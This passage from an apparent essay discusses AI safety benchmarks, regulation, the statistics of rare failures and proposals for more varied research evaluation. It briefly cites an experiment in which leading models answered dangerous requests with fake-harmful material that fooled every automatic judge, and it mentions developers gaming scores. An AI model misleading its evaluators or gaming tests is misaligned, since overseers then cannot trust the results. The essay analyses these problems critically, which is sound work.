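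For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Building them takes time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and one of its main reasons was that the technical standards weren't ready.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they too choose which tests to run. Legal requirements also apply to universities, at least formally. ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the AI Act where it applies to them.

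These laws have created demand for evaluations, but not yet for a particular score. Developers must show that they tested for danger, so they have reason to pay for evaluators and evaluations. They have less reason to outdo each other on safety, because regulators don't rank them.

### The case against a safety race

Some people would prefer to keep it that way, partly because scores are most dangerous when the most depends on them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes scores that guide development from scores that certify a finished system. A developer that misreads a score during development wastes some of its own training, whereas certifying a bad system harms users who had no part in the test. A company that doubts a benchmark can also try the product before committing to it, while a regulator is much less able to do so.

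A safety race would make this worse. Developers have the strongest motive to game a score when it decides whether they may sell a product, which is also when a false pass does the most harm. The scoring may also be easy to fool. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models answered dangerous requests with material that looked harmful but wouldn't work, which fooled every automatic judge that relied on the answers alone. The models looked less safe than they were, but a judge that can't tell working instructions from fake ones is a poor basis for either granting or refusing a licence.

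Passing a test is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a leaflet program answers $n$ questions without giving dangerous advice. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 perfect answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be 0.3%. If patients ask a million questions a day, that would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines": a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. Showing four nines takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many. They argue that when a failure could cause a disaster humanity could not recover from, reliability should keep being improved, however many nines a system already has.

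Even this calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed report mainly a pass or failure rate, which ignores how often each situation comes up. Suppose a test has 100 questions on each of ten subjects, and one program fails ten questions about doses while another fails ten about storage. Both have a failure rate of 1%. If half of all real questions are about doses and 5% are about storage, the first program will fail 5% of the time in use and the second 0.5%. The first program's mistakes are also more likely to kill somebody. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm.

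Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to work more like safety engineering, where a standard sets a maximum probability of dangerous failure for each kind of system. Such a limit would be a much better requirement than "80% on the safety test". Setting it requires data on how people use AI systems and what goes wrong, and the companies hold much of that data.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to score some risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known problems with known triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Just two test for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. If money and prestige go to high scores, companies will fix the problems that benchmarks test for, and people may feel reassured about the problems they don't. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who support safety metrics, also warn about a false sense of security.

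I think rare failures limit what passing a safety test can show, but they are a weaker reason not to test. A program that fails 5% of its safety questions is worse than one that fails 0.1%, even if neither result proves that the program is safe. A minimum score can keep out clearly bad systems. The danger is that people will treat every system above the minimum as proven safe and cut back on monitoring after release.

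### More than one way to judge research

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) take the last objection further in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They think competition on benchmarks could keep the field from discovering what safety research needs. They presented the paper in an oral session at ICML in July 2026.

Their central idea is exaptation, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. They argue that research works similarly: graphics chips came from video games, and the attention mechanism in today's language models grew out of work on translation. Ideas like these have to survive for years while they look uncompetitive, and they can't do that in a field that rewards only benchmark scores.

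They think this matters more for safety than for ability. A score on bird photographs measures something definite because people can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird. People can't agree in the same way on what counts as interpretable or aligned with human values, so a benchmark for such a property speeds up progress towards whichever definition caught on first.

The distinction between questions of fact and questions that need deliberation is real but drawn too sharply, because many safety questions involve both. Whether two medicines are dangerous together is a question of fact, as is whether a set of instructions would produce a working weapon. People have to deliberate about how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Benchmarks can help with the factual part.

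Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but stop them from deciding everything. Conferences could score papers under several systems, such as one that rewards novelty and another that rewards performance, and accept the best from each. Conferences could also choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality. Some venues and grants would be reserved for work that can't be compared on a benchmark, and funders would support that work for longer. Lotfi and colleagues don't give amounts for this funding, but they say that the protection should have a time limit and that funders should track the results.

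Conferences have started to do some of this. For 2026, NeurIPS lets authors choose a type for their paper, and reviewers apply the criteria differently to each. They should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and they should expect unusual datasets in a paper built around a practical need, which would help the student with the phone program. There are also types for very original ideas and for negative results, both with a high bar. Reviewers may not follow these instructions, since those at the 2013 AAAI conference often ignored similar ones. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) proposes a track for papers showing that earlier work is wrong, which would give researchers a reason to spend two days breaking a published defence.

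Lotfi and colleagues answer five objections to their own argument. One is that benchmarks have produced extraordinary results. They reply that benchmarks also needed something to select from, such as neural networks, which a few researchers kept working on when the approach was out of fashion. That is fair, but the same history shows that unfashionable ideas could survive in a field full of benchmarks.

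A second objection is that the theory can't be refuted, because nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. Its proponents concede that they can't point to a particular lost discovery, and compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove useful. This comparison justifies some variety, but doesn't show how much. One of their own examples also counts against the theory. In 2014 a reviewer thought the paper introducing generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images, might not be strong enough for NeurIPS, but the conference accepted it.

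Protected venues might also accept bad work. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't tell which neglected papers deserve attention, so they would still require rigour, clarity or novelty. Critics might add that rich company laboratories already fund exploratory research. Their answer is that those laboratories choose questions that suit them, and safety research may benefit everybody without giving any one company an advantage. This is their strongest answer because it identifies work that ordinary competition is likely to leave undone.

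The fifth objection is that safety needs more measurement. The reply is that safety does need metrics, but researchers should check that a metric tracks the real goal before it is used to decide who gets published or funded. Law is a particular concern because a benchmark that becomes a legal standard is much harder to revise than a habit among researchers. The EU partly avoids this problem by requiring state-of-the-art protocols without naming them. This lets regulators drop a test once developers learn to game it, but until regulators settle on common tests, developers have a good deal of freedom to choose the ones they expect to pass.
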